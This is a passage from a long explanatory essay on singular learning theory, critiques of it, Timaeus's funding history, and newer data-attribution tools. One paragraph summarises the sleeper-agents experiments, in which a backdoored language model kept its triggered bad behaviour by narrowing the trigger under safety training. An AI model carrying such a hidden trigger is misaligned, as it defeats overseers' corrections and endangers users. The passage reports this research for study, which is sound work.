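Vanessa Kosoy's view of what to emphasise was nearly the opposite of Murfet's. In a review for LessWrong's retrospective on 2023 posts, she called the July 2023 agenda of Hoogland and colleagues one of the most interesting in alignment, because it tries to understand deep learning directly and with a powerful mathematical tool. But she would have put generalisation at the centre, with or without phase transitions, because alignment methods must themselves generalise correctly and researchers need to know under what conditions they will. She also thought that a sufficiently universal theory of generalisation might help to infer human values from behaviour, if human behaviour comes from a similar learning process.

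She wrote that SLT lacks two things it needs for that. The first is a link from ideal Bayesian inference, which takes far too much computation to carry out, to SGD or some other practical algorithm. The second is an account of what is special about neural networks, perhaps a relation between λ and some other measure of simplicity that people have independent reasons to trust. She thought SLT would become the theory of deep learning if researchers found both.

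Murfet had already admitted to Skalse that both were missing, so he and Kosoy differed mainly about strategy. Murfet wanted to work on what the theory could already address, while Kosoy wanted the programme to aim at what would make it most useful for alignment. The experiments so far give her view some support, since the useful measurements on small transformers did not depend on sudden transitions.

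### From the posterior to SGD

Skalse thought experiments had shown Bayesian learning and SGD to be similar enough that the gap between them did not worry him. Murfet thought the gap was larger, and told him so. Mathematicians have several ways to narrow it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian rule.

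A more common approach is to treat SGD as a sampler. The random choice of batches makes each step noisy, so training resembles SGLD. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), this requires batches that are small compared with the data set and noise whose pattern varies slowly as the weights change. If the noise is also equally strong in every direction, SGD with small steps samples from a posterior softened by an amount that depends on the learning rate and batch size. The assumption of equal noise is the weak point, because the noise in real training is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) also starts from a comparison with diffusion and uses LLC estimates to relate the path of SGD to Bayesian learning.

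The most substantial result is in Larsson's *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (August 2026). Larsson starts a learner at a setting that already fits its training data perfectly and studies where noise moves it as the learning rate shrinks to zero. The learner can move within the set of perfect settings but can't leave it.

In the crossing-lines model, with loss a²b², a learner that starts on the line b = 0 is continually pushed slightly off it by noise. The loss rises more steeply on either side of the line the further a is from zero, so the learner has more room near the crossing. On average, this moves a towards zero with a force proportional to 1/a, which grows without limit near the crossing, and the learner stays at the crossing once it arrives. If the loss is instead a⁴b², the line b = 0 has λ = 1/2 and the line a = 0 has λ = 1/4. A learner on the line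 b = 0 then drifts to the crossing and moves on to the line with the lower λ. It stays on that line permanently, though it keeps moving along it.

Larsson argues from examples like these, and from a general theorem about the quantities that govern such processes, that the learner moves through increasingly singular sets of solutions. If so, training would tend towards low λ even though it computes no posterior. In the plain crossing-lines model, this tendency looks even stronger than in Bayesian learning, which only weakly favours the crossing.

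This narrows the first of Kosoy's gaps but does not close it. Larsson did not prove that the process converges to the limit he describes. He assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that the loss is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks. His result also concerns the training loss on a fixed set of examples as the learning rate shrinks, while Watanabe's theorems concern the average loss over all possible data as the number of examples grows. λ has a proven connection with error on new data only in Watanabe's setting, and Larsson lists connecting the two settings as an open problem.

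### Programs and their errors

The main work on how λ relates to simplicity is *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025; revised September 2026). It develops an idea from *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) and concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program.

Programs are discrete, so one can't move a small distance from one to another, and there is initially no loss landscape to study. Murfet and Troiani create one using a universal machine, which runs a program by looking up its instructions on a tape. They let the machine misread each entry with some probability, and these probabilities are the parameters. An ordinary program is the point where all of them are zero. Around a program that solves a given task, the loss rises in directions where misreadings produce wrong answers and stays flat in directions where they don't. The curvature of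 the loss can therefore be calculated by counting which errors make which outputs wrong.

One worked example is a small machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its program has 30 possible directions of error. For six short inputs and two steps of computation, 24 of them have no effect on the curvature. Errors in the other six cancel out in two combinations, so the loss curves in only four directions. The steepest include the error one would expect to be most damaging, where the machine finds an A and then loses the record of it.

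This shows how λ can depend on the internal structure of a program. Two programs that give identical answers can have different values of λ, so the posterior can favour one over the other. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism, and they offer its extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, researchers have a reason to look for internal structure in the geometry of the loss, as Timaeus does.

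The results also partly support Skalse's complaint. A program that corrects its own errors while running has a flatter loss around it, and Murfet and Troiani use this to derive upper limits on its λ. Error correction usually makes a program more elaborate, so the posterior gives more weight to programs that are robust to small disturbances, which need not be the shortest. This is a reasonable idea of simplicity, but not the one most readers would have had in mind when told that Occam's razor applies to networks. The results also leave the most important part of the gap that Kosoy described, because nothing in the construction is specific to neural networks.

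### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, set SGD aside and asked whether SLT describes even Bayesian learning in networks of realistic size. He accepted that Watanabe's formula is correct for any fixed network given enough data. But he worried that the amount of data needed might, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of parameters, which would make the theorem "true but boring" for real models.

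One difficulty is that singularities are fragile. The valley with excess loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding a tiny term, 0.001w², changes λ to 1/2, because the added term dominates close to the bottom. The term makes little difference until the tolerance falls below about one in a million, so a learner with far fewer than a million examples still behaves as if λ were 1/4. The theorem gives 1/2 because it describes the limit of infinite data. Real networks contain approximate singularities like this everywhere, and Vaintrob pointed out that almost any small change to a loss function removes its singularities, except those that the network's design guarantees.

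This is harmless with one parameter, since one can say that the valley looks singular up to a million examples, but it is harder to handle with thousands of directions that flatten out at different scales. Vaintrob's example is a network that learns to reproduce a large matrix as a product of two others, as in LoRA, a widely used method for adjusting a trained model cheaply. Any matrix can be broken into independent components of decreasing strength. Applying SLT requires some strengths to be zero and the others to be large enough for the data to reveal them clearly. In matrices from real networks, most strengths instead follow a power law, falling roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th component. With an exponent of 0.4, the thousandth component is still 6 per cent as strong as the first, and the next one is only 0.04 per cent weaker, so no gap separates the strong components from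 the negligible ones. Vaintrob reported that the SLT prediction then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, though he left out much of the mathematics and promised a fuller account.

His other example is a network that learns addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A theory borrowed from the physics of large systems predicts the network's Bayesian behaviour, and experiments confirm this. To a first approximation, each neuron draws its weights at random from one fixed distribution, and the answer is right because the errors of many neurons average out. No single singularity governs the free energy. The leading term of the free energy contains a number that must be computed as an integral, whereas a learning coefficient is always a fraction.

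The closest thing to a reply is what Murfet had told Skalse in 2023, that whether formulas for large n are useful at realistic n is an empirical question. He said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well for the toy model of superposition, with only several hundred examples, but whether it would still help with large language models was open. This is fair, but the toy model has 18 parameters, and Vaintrob's objection is about networks with very many parameters. Chen and Murfet's idea of a resolution dial partly answers him, because it treats an LLC estimate as a description of the landscape at a chosen scale. It doesn't help if the estimate changes at every scale, as it would with the power law. Murfet and Troiani also warn that the smaller terms in the free energy formula may matter a lot for programs, and call λ a starting point.

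(Vaintrob seems to have changed his own mind. A commenter under Skalse's post, apparently Vaintrob to judge by the joint work he mentions, expected realistic data sets to be large enough for approximate singularities to show up in measurements, and thought the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling was the more serious problem.)

None of the theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 described here narrows this gap. Larsson's theorem needs an exact set of perfect solutions, and he leaves open whether anything similar holds for nearly perfect solutions.

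Vaintrob was nevertheless enthusiastic about Timaeus's experiments. In his view, the LLC estimator measures something like heat capacity, which is how a system's energy responds to temperature, and one can measure that in any system, singular or not. He would have liked researchers to describe their results in those terms and stop assuming that a singularity explains them. He also said that in the cases of interest the estimates do not stabilise with scale as SLT predicts, which fits what Urdshals and colleagues found when they varied β for the Pythia models. If he is right, the measurements on small transformers may still be useful, but Watanabe's theorems give no assurance that the same methods will work on larger models.

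## How did the case to funders change, and who paid?

Timaeus had to raise money while these questions were still open. It made its case in three public documents between the summer of 2023 and early 2025. In the first, it asked for help to find out whether developmental interpretability worked at all. In the last, it aimed to make the leading AI models safer within a year.

### From testing the idea to using it

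In their 2023 Manifund proposal, the applicants asked for six months to assess whether the agenda was viable. They had no other funding yet but had sent similar, broader requests to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

When Hoogland reported on the project in 2024, he called it a major success. He wrote that the main predictions of SLT had held up in several settings, and that the priority was now "to make direct contact with alignment" rather than only to help people understand neural networks.

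Around the middle of 2024, Timaeus turned this priority into a funding request. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to spend over eight months. Timaeus had enough money to last until 1 January 2025. It proposed to study safety training, in which developers further train a language model to refuse harmful requests. It wanted to learn how deeply this training changes the model and how easily more training can undo it. It proposed four projects on such questions, including a first understanding-based evaluation. It had just begun a fifth with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit in Sydney that advises Australian companies and government on AI policy, and hoped the institute would help its findings reach regulators. More than half the budget, $355,000, was for researchers and research assistants, and only $55,000 was for computing.

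Some of the claims in this request went further than the evidence. Timaeus told donors that the LLC was ready for models with billions of parameters. Later in the same text, it wrote that it had extensive experience with models of millions of parameters and more limited experience with hundreds of millions. It foresaw no fundamental obstacle to scaling up another tenfold, but expected researchers to need time at each new size to work out how to set up the sampler. It also told donors that hidden stages were common in "larger more realistic models". The transformers it cited for this were larger than the toy models, but had at most about 3 million parameters.

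Timaeus also said it was well placed to answer questions about safety training because "SLT is a theory of generalization". This is true in that Watanabe's theorems concern error on new data. But donors would have wanted to know how a large model generalises from a small number of safety examples, and Murfet had told Skalse only months earlier that SLT was far from explaining how networks generalise in practice.

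The third document was *Timaeus in 2024*, a review that Timaeus published in early 2025. In it, Timaeus now described a portfolio of research meant to be useful "across a range of different timelines". In AI safety, a timeline is an estimate of how long it will take to build AI systems far more capable than today's. A method that needs ten years of work is little use if such systems arrive in three, so a group that doesn't know which to expect has reason to pursue several methods that need different amounts of time.

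Timaeus was betting on three lines of work. The most near-term was a set of applications to current models, two of them in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. With these it hoped to show "concrete safety improvements for current frontier models" (the most capable ones available) "within the next 6-12 months", or by early 2026 at the latest. It expected new techniques for finding circuits during 2025, and better ways of training models to behave well in two years or more.

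In the same review, Timaeus admitted that its experiments on small networks had not shown that the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that they would make any difference to safety. These were large gaps for a group that had given itself at most a year.

Van Wingerden and colleagues had already named understanding-based evaluations as a goal at the launch. By 2025 the group had added a deadline and committed to working on models that other people were already using.

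### Why work on current models?

Timaeus gave three reasons for choosing these projects in the 2024 proposal: the questions suited its tools, they were a step towards understanding-based evaluations, and they would prepare it to study "sharp left turns", a term for the possibility that an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour does not. These were reasons for a group with this agenda to choose the projects, but none was an argument that current models put people at risk and that SLT could protect them.

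In the 2025 review, Timaeus said that its research still focused on extreme risks from superintelligent systems, and gave three other reasons for near-term work:

- It could test and improve its techniques on real systems.
- What it learned from today's models would inform its approach to later ones.
- Practical results would earn it the credibility to influence how people develop more advanced AI.

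Testing on real systems is the best of these reasons, because it holds even if the applications fail. The group had checked its account of stages only on small transformers. It would have learned a lot from a clear failure on a large model, though others would have benefited only if it published the result.

The hope that this work will teach researchers about later systems is harder to assess. The measurements must mean the same thing as models grow, but the sampler needs new settings at each model size.

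A group gains credibility only from success that outsiders can see, and a cautious report brings less of it, so the group has an incentive to describe early results generously. Seeking credibility is still reasonable, because developers would have little reason to listen to a group that had worked out how dangerous models form but had never learned anything useful about an existing model.

All three reasons support trying the tools on current models, but none is grounds for expecting safety improvements within a year, so a funder could accept them all and still doubt the deadline.

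### What *You Are What You Eat* argued

The theory behind the wider case appeared in a position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, 2025), which Hoogland, Murfet and others at Timaeus and Melbourne co-wrote. As Timaeus summarised it, the paper connects training data to a model's behaviour in three steps:

1. The training data and the design of the network determine the loss landscape.
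2. The landscape and the training method determine how learning proceeds.
3. The course of learning determines which algorithms the network ends up with, and so how it behaves on new inputs.

This is hard to dispute if it is read only as a chain of causes. But chance also plays a part, because training depends on the random starting point too, as Saphra's text classifiers had shown.

The more ambitious claim is that structure in the data leaves a recognisable mark at each step. If it does, researchers can infer the algorithm by measuring the landscape, which Timaeus called "reading", and developers can alter the data to get the algorithm they want, which it called "writing". In a sense, developers already do this when they train a model on examples of good behaviour or people's ratings of its answers, but they can't see what the training changes inside the model. Timaeus hoped to replace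 some of the guesswork with measurements.

Its best evidence was that refined LLCs had helped link patterns in the text to particular attention heads in the 3-million-parameter language model. That is still far from choosing a large model's algorithm through its data.

The paper also gave a reason to worry about current training methods. Developers choose training data so that the behaviour they intend fits it well. But the free energy formula trades off fit against complexity, so training may favour a simpler solution over the intended one. Hoogland later called this problem the "Occam gap".

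Suppose a developer wants an assistant that helps with every request except a rare, dangerous kind. The intended solution includes the exception. A simpler solution helps with everything. Let the dangerous requests make up one in 10,000 training examples, let the simpler solution's loss be 3 higher on each of them, and let its learning coefficient λ be lower by 10. (These numbers are invented.) The simpler solution's average loss is then only 0.0003 higher. The two solutions tie when

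n / log n = 10 / 0.0003 ≈ 33,300

which gives n ≈ 430,000. By then the training data have included about 43 dangerous requests. With any fewer, the posterior favours the assistant that helps with everything, even though the intended one fits the data better.

If only one example in 100,000 is a dangerous request, the tie comes at about 5.2 million examples, 52 of them dangerous. So the developer could fix the problem by adding more of the rare cases to the data, if she knew they were missing. In this sense, the paper's argument makes the choice of data a tool for alignment.

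More data of the same kind doesn't help if the two solutions answer all of it equally well, because the posterior favours the simpler one from the start and by a growing margin. If λ differs by only 2, the odds in its favour after a million examples are about 10^12 to 1. Both solutions would also do equally well on a test made up of similar examples, so the test couldn't distinguish them. This connects the argument to understanding-based evaluations, in which testers would also look at how the model reached its answers.

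Others had reached the same worry without SLT. In experiments on "sleeper agents", Hubinger and co-authors trained a language model to behave badly only when it saw a certain trigger. When they then trained the model against the bad behaviour, it learned to respond to a more specific trigger instead of losing the behaviour. They suggested that SGD tends to make simple modifications, and that narrowing the trigger was simpler than removing the behaviour. SLT offered a number, λ, to make "simpler" precise.

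Nobody can measure the λ of a solution that training hasn't found, so a developer can't compare the intended solution with the alternatives in advance. She also can't judge by looking at the rules, because λ is not simplicity in the ordinary sense, as Murfet and Skalse had agreed. Nor is the simpler solution always the worse one, since it was the general rule in Carroll and colleagues' regression experiment. The argument shows how training could produce the wrong solution even when the right one fits the data better, but not how often this happens in large models. It also assumes that SGD makes something like the trade-off in the formula.

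### The grants

The two italicized rows below are totals that Timaeus gave at different times. They overlap with the individual grants, so adding up the column would count some money twice.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors and small donors on Manifund | 2023 | $144,650 | Find out whether developmental interpretability is viable | |
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF and Lightspeed Grants | Second half of 2023 | $455,400 | General support | |
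| *All funders, by Timaeus's count* | October 2023 to mid-2024 | About $800,000 | | Includes the SFF money and almost certainly the first Manifund grant |
| Donors on Manifund | From 2024 | $80,680 of $670,000 sought | Apply the research to immediate safety concerns | |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2025 | $1,557,000 | Operating expenses | |
| *All funders, by Timaeus's count* | For 2025 | About $2.5 million | | Very probably includes the Open Philanthropy money |
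| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's later name) | 2025 | About $2 million | None in Manifund's account | Some of it must lie outside the $2.5 million |
| UK AISI | By October 2025 | No figure in Hoogland's account | Joint research, including work on compressing models | May be partly in the $2.5 million |

The first money came mainly from regrantors, people whom Manifund gives a budget to donate as they see fit. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, names four who gave $143,200 between them: Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. Smaller donors gave the rest. Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Kidd helps to run.

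Richardson, who works for Manifund, thought this was regranting at its best, because Hubinger could act on knowledge of Hoogland that outsiders lacked. Richardson liked the proposal's novelty, detailed plan and team. He also thought it was "big if true", since the strong version of the thesis might well be wrong but would matter a lot if right. On this reasoning, a funder can back the project without expecting it to succeed.

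According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant table (2023), Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, gave Timaeus $426,000 through the fund's own process. He gave another $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, a scheme that ran alongside it. Manifund's figure of $455,000 is the sum of the two, and Richardson's $500,000 seems to be a loose rounding. Tallinn also gave $20,000 to the organisers of the Berkeley summit.

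At SFF, each of six recommenders estimated how much good further money would do at each applicant, and an algorithm distributed funds by following each recommender's estimates in turn. SFF warns that this tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. The grant therefore shows that at least one recommender rated Timaeus highly, but not that the panel agreed.

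By mid-2024, Timaeus reported $800,000 in funding from Manifund, SFF, the Long Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. If that includes all of the 2023 money from Manifund and Tallinn, about $200,000 came from elsewhere. The new request for $670,000 raised only $80,680, or 12 per cent, nearly all of it from two donations of $50,000 and $30,000.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, then gave far more than any earlier funder. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, records two grants totalling $1,557,000 in *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). They were awarded in January 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy's own list of grants gives the same total.

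Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) mentions two grants to Timaeus from Coefficient Giving in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The $1.5 million grant is presumably the one awarded in January. The evidence for the $2 million grant is Manifund's account. Shortly after the January award, Timaeus had put its funding for the year at about $2.5 million, so the $2 million probably came later or was partly for later years. Timaeus, which had started with four people and $145,000, now had eight people and expected to have as many as twelve.

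### Gleave's assessment

Few of these donors publicly explained why they gave. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, did so in two comments under Timaeus's 2024 proposal. He was impressed by how well the group had executed its plans, and said it had quickly built a strong team that worked well together and produced a substantial amount of research and outreach. He also gave it some credit for popularizing research on how networks change during training. EleutherAI, the research group that released the Pythia models, had begun similar interpretability work.

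Gleave didn't claim to have evaluated the research in depth, and asked people not to defer to him on it. He said he didn't understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable. He was also sceptical of this type of theory because he had seen several elegant approximations, such as the neural tangent kernel, fail to explain much.

The neural tangent kernel describes networks with extremely wide layers. In such a network, training hardly moves any single parameter, so a straight-line approximation around the starting point w₀ remains accurate throughout:

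output at w ≈ output at w₀ + (gradient of the output at w₀) · (w − w₀)

This idealised network then learns like a linear model with features fixed by its random starting point, so mathematicians can calculate exactly what it will learn. But real networks develop new features during training, which seems to account for much of their success and is the property people most want to explain.

The comparison fits SLT in that its central theorems also describe a limit, which is the root of Vaintrob's objection. But SLT does not assume that a network's internal structure stays fixed, and the group's main experiments were about how that structure changes. Gleave used the comparison only to say that he would need more evidence than usual before believing in the approach. If it proved to be a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice and switch to something more valuable.

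Gleave declared two conflicts of interest, which he considered small. He was an informal adviser to Timaeus and met its staff about once a month, but had no authority over it. Hoogland also worked from FAR.Labs, a shared office that belongs to Gleave's organisation, which might earn a little more rent if Timaeus grew. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant and thanked Gleave for the disclosure. Chen wrote that Manifund doesn't generally require donors to be free of such conflicts, as long as they declare them.

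Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, and Gleave was advising Hoogland's organisation, so these two early supporters knew the group better than strangers would but were also less independent. Gleave vouched only for the people and left others to judge the mathematics.

### Did the near-term case bring in the money?

The near-term case can't have brought in the first $600,000, because the regrantors paid for a test of viability and Tallinn's grants also came before the 2024 proposal. Timaeus built only one appeal openly around near-term applications, and it raised $80,680. Some of that money may have had little to do with those applications, since Gleave praised the team and its outreach and mentioned none of the proposed projects.

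The table gives both an exact figure and a stated purpose for four sums: the two from Manifund, the one from Tallinn and the one from Open Philanthropy. They total about $2.24 million, of which about 90 per cent was for general support or operating expenses and less than 4 per cent was for the near-term proposal.

Good Ventures' published reason for the Open Philanthropy grant is that SLT might help people understand how data and network design determine generalisation, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". This is close to the argument of *You Are What You Eat*, and it gives no date and doesn't mention current models. The award also came before the 2025 review was published, so the public promise of improvements within 6 to 12 months was not the reason for it. Open Philanthropy might still have found the near-term case persuasive, since a grant for operating expenses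 can reflect any part of an organisation's plans, and Timaeus may have made the same arguments in private that it made on Manifund.

Timaeus had a financial reason to emphasise applications. In a 2024 comment about another organisation, Kidd wrote that mainstream AI safety funders had moved towards applied technical research, and he also noticed the large ones moving away from interpretability. This would have affected a group that described itself as doing mathematical interpretability. But Hoogland had announced the turn towards alignment when he closed the first project, and he gave a scientific reason for it, so the financial incentive doesn't show that Timaeus changed its research to please funders.

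Hoogland explained the later money differently. He told Richardson that the first Manifund grant let the group start months earlier, and that it was public, so other funders could see who was backing the work and why. He was "pretty sure" this had helped significantly in winning support from SFF and other grantmakers. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found the money anyway.

Richardson also wrote in 2025 that research had validated the agenda's key insight that phase transitions exist and are important. Timaeus had stopped using the term "phase transitions" more than a year earlier. Richardson called his judgements low-confidence and his understanding of the agenda shallow, but he still presented the 2023 hypothesis as a confirmed result in a funder's published review of its own grant.

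The near-term case probably mattered most to the UK AISI, which had a practical use for the results. Its two projects with Timaeus examined whether models pass tests by memorising answers and how far a thief could compress a stolen model. In August 2026, Hoogland named the institute among the funders that had kept Timaeus going after its Manifund appeal fell short. He said the shortfall was one reason Timaeus never tried to complete all four projects proposed in the appeal.

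## What can the newer tools do on language models?

Researchers could use refined LLCs to tell which attention head to examine, but not which pieces of text the head had responded to. Starting in 2025, Timaeus built tools that link individual pieces of data to individual parts of the network. It then used one of these tools to choose data that would produce a structure it wanted.

Three of the tools, called susceptibilities, Bayesian influence functions and patterning, rely on the same local sampling as the LLC. Researchers record two quantities at each draw and compute their covariance, rather than only averaging the loss. The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

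A covariance of this kind can stand in for an experiment on the training data. Under the softened posterior, a setting with average loss L has weight e^(−nβL). Shift the data slightly towards one example, whose loss is ℓ, so that L becomes L + h(ℓ − L) for some small h. Settings that do badly on this example now lose probability. For any quantity φ that depends on the parameters, calculus gives

rate of change of the average of φ, as h grows = −nβ × Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

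So researchers can predict how φ would respond to different data by sampling around the model they already have. But this only predicts how the posterior near that model would respond, and they would have to retrain to find out whether SGD responds the same way.

### How a component responds to data

For a susceptibility, φ is the rise in overall loss when the weights of one component, usually an attention head, move while the rest of the network stays fixed. Leaving out the factor nβ,

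susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

In an example with invented numbers, the sampler makes four draws in which only one head's weights move. The overall loss rises by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the loss on one closing bracket exceeds the overall loss by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The covariance between these two sets of numbers is 0.0625, so the susceptibility is −0.0625. The negative value means that disturbing this head worsens predictions of the bracket more than predictions of text in general, and that extra copies of the bracket in the data would hold the head closer to its trained weights. A positive value would mean that extra copies let the head move further from them.

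Garrett Baker, George Wang, Hoogland and Murfet introduced susceptibilities in 2025, using the 3-million-parameter language model from the earlier experiments. They found that a leading pattern in the measurements linked repeated text to the induction heads. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues studied a larger model, the 14-million-parameter Pythia-14M, using 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers. For each token they computed one susceptibility per attention head, which gave a list of numbers describing how the whole model responds to that token.

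They then grouped tokens with similar lists by linking each token to its nearest neighbours and searching for sets with low conductance, meaning that few of a set's links lead out of it. This gave 510 clusters, compared with the handful of patterns in the earlier work. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They also checked 30 clusters at random, and in most of them a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens.

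The clusters reflect how a token is used as well as how it is spelled. Asterisks for multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and the opening bracket in f(x) is separate from those in a list of answers (a), (b), (c). Different tokens used in the same way can also share a cluster, as the letters h, u, y, o and w do when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

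Gordon and colleagues explain this with the "modes" that Chen and Murfet used to describe patterns in text. They show that a token's list of susceptibilities is a sum of the model's responses to the modes, weighted by how much each mode accounts for that token. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore get similar lists, and a pattern that the model hasn't learned should not separate them. Nobody can compute the modes of real text in full, so the match between clusters and modes is still a hypothesis.

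The obvious alternative is the sparse autoencoder, the most common tool for finding features in language models. It is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with sparse autoencoder features that others had extracted from Pythia-70M. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. By this test, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 per cent) had a match.

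They rightly warned against reading too much into this figure. The features came from a model five times as large, and each token belongs to at most one cluster but can activate several features. The figure also gives only the share of clusters with a matching feature, not the share of features with a matching cluster. It shows that the two methods partly agree, but not that susceptibilities find things that sparse autoencoders miss. Susceptibilities may need less data, since the clusters came from 780,000 tokens, while a well-known early sparse autoencoder needed 8 billion data points. But each token takes more compute to measure, because the model has to process it again at every draw of the sampler.

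Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the clusters persist in larger models. They kept the 510 sets of tokens, recomputed the susceptibilities in Pythia models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and measured conductance again. Random sets of tokens score about 1, and the clusters scored well below that in every model, so their tokens still belonged together. But when the researchers searched the larger models for clusters from scratch, they found only 241 to 358, even though a larger model has presumably learned more patterns. They suggest that sampling gets harder in larger models, that distances get noisier, and that responses to many more patterns blur the groups. Any of these would be a problem for a method meant for models hundreds of times larger than those tested.

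It is also unclear how much the clusters reveal about the model's internals. Months and closing HTML tags are patterns in the text that someone could find without looking at a network. The susceptibilities show that the model responds to these patterns and which heads are involved. Researchers would still need to intervene to learn what the heads do with the patterns.

### Influence without the Hessian

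Safety researchers often want to know which training examples caused a behaviour. The reliable way to find out is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare, but this is far too expensive to do for every example. Influence functions, which statisticians have used since the 1970s, estimate the result instead. If g is the slope of the loss on a single example and H is the Hessian of the total training loss, the influence of training example i on the loss of example j is

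−gⱼ · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

A negative value means that giving i more weight would lower the loss on j.

A simple case is a model that estimates one number w from 100 measurements z, with loss ½(w − z)² on each. Suppose the best estimate is 0. The loss on a measurement of 2 then has slope −2, the loss on a measurement of 3 has slope −3, and H is 100, so the influence of the first on the second is −0.06. You can check this by raising the first measurement's weight by a tenth. The best estimate moves to about 0.002, and the loss on the second falls by about 0.006, a tenth of 0.06.

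This formula fails in a neural network because some directions have no curvature, so H has no inverse. H is also very large, with a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the curvature in every direction and approximate the rest. The leading approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately. It handles only certain types of layer, and more computation doesn't eliminate its errors.

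Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the formula with a covariance between two losses under local sampling:

Bayesian influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

In the example with 100 measurements, this gives −0.06005, which is the classical answer plus a small correction. The correction comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula ignores. In a flat direction, the sampler's pull towards the trained parameters keeps the covariance finite. To leading order, this pull has the same effect as the constant that others add to the curvature. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) therefore extends the usual method rather than being a rival idea of influence.

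Kreer and colleagues tested the BIF by retraining ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, on many random subsets of its data. They checked how well each method's scores predicted the resulting losses. The BIF did about as well as EK-FAC. It was slightly worse on larger sets of examples, by less than the margin of error, and slightly better on smaller ones. Both beat two methods that use less compute, and EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

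The speed comparison reverses on large language models. On the biggest Pythia models in the benchmark, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of memory. The benchmark measured the influence of 400 training passages on 18 queries. Having so few queries favors the BIF, because EK-FAC needs a lot of computation before it produces any score and can spread that computation over many queries. The BIF also gives the influence of every token on every other token in one run, which would be impractical with EK-FAC. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three".

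But they didn't run a retraining test on these large models, because it would have taken too much compute. They did run one on a language model, Pythia-14M, by fine-tuning it on different subsets of data. There the BIF did worse than EK-FAC, which they blamed on the difficulty of sampling in language models. The evidence that the BIF is accurate therefore comes from a small image classifier. Nobody has checked its accuracy on the language models where it was shown to be fast, so its speed there is of little use to a developer who can't tell whether it identifies the right data.

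Other methods have also reached larger scales. Kreer and colleagues describe TrackStar, which uses compressed gradients to attribute the behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter model to a training set of 160 billion tokens. It can need up to 87 terabytes of storage. The BIF needs far less storage, but it works on a chosen subset of the data, so someone has to guess beforehand where the influential examples might be.

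### When an example matters

An influence function normally gives one number for each pair of examples, calculated at the end of training. That number could be misleading if networks learn in stages, because an example that helps at one stage may do harm at another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used SLT's account of phase transitions to predict that influence can change sign during training and will often peak at a transition.

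The argument considers a posterior divided between two regions, U and V. The covariance of two losses has a part that arises within each region and a part that arises because the losses differ between regions. The second part is

(share in U) × (share in V) × (change in ℓᵢ from U to V) × (change in ℓⱼ from U to V)

If both losses are 2 lower in V than in U, this part is 1 when the posterior is evenly split between the regions and only 0.04 when 99 per cent of it is in one region. If one loss is 2 lower in V and the other is 2 higher, an even split gives −1, so the influence is briefly strong in the opposite direction. The largest peaks occur for the examples whose losses differ most between the two regions.

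Lee and colleagues first tested this in a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. Such networks are known to learn broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early in training, the example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, when the network was separating mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn. The researchers found the same pattern using the BIF, an exact calculation, and retraining without "dog".

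They also removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, at different points in training. The effect on "cat" was largest at the points the BIF had indicated. Removing "dog" did the most harm at around pass 3,000 and the most good at around pass 6,000. This is a strong test because only the timing changes.

It is weaker evidence for SLT, since gradient descent alone explains why linear networks learn in stages. Lee and colleagues also saw the changes when they computed the classical influence function, with its added constant, at successive checkpoints. The discovery therefore depends more on looking at checkpoints, as Saphra had recommended, than on using covariances.

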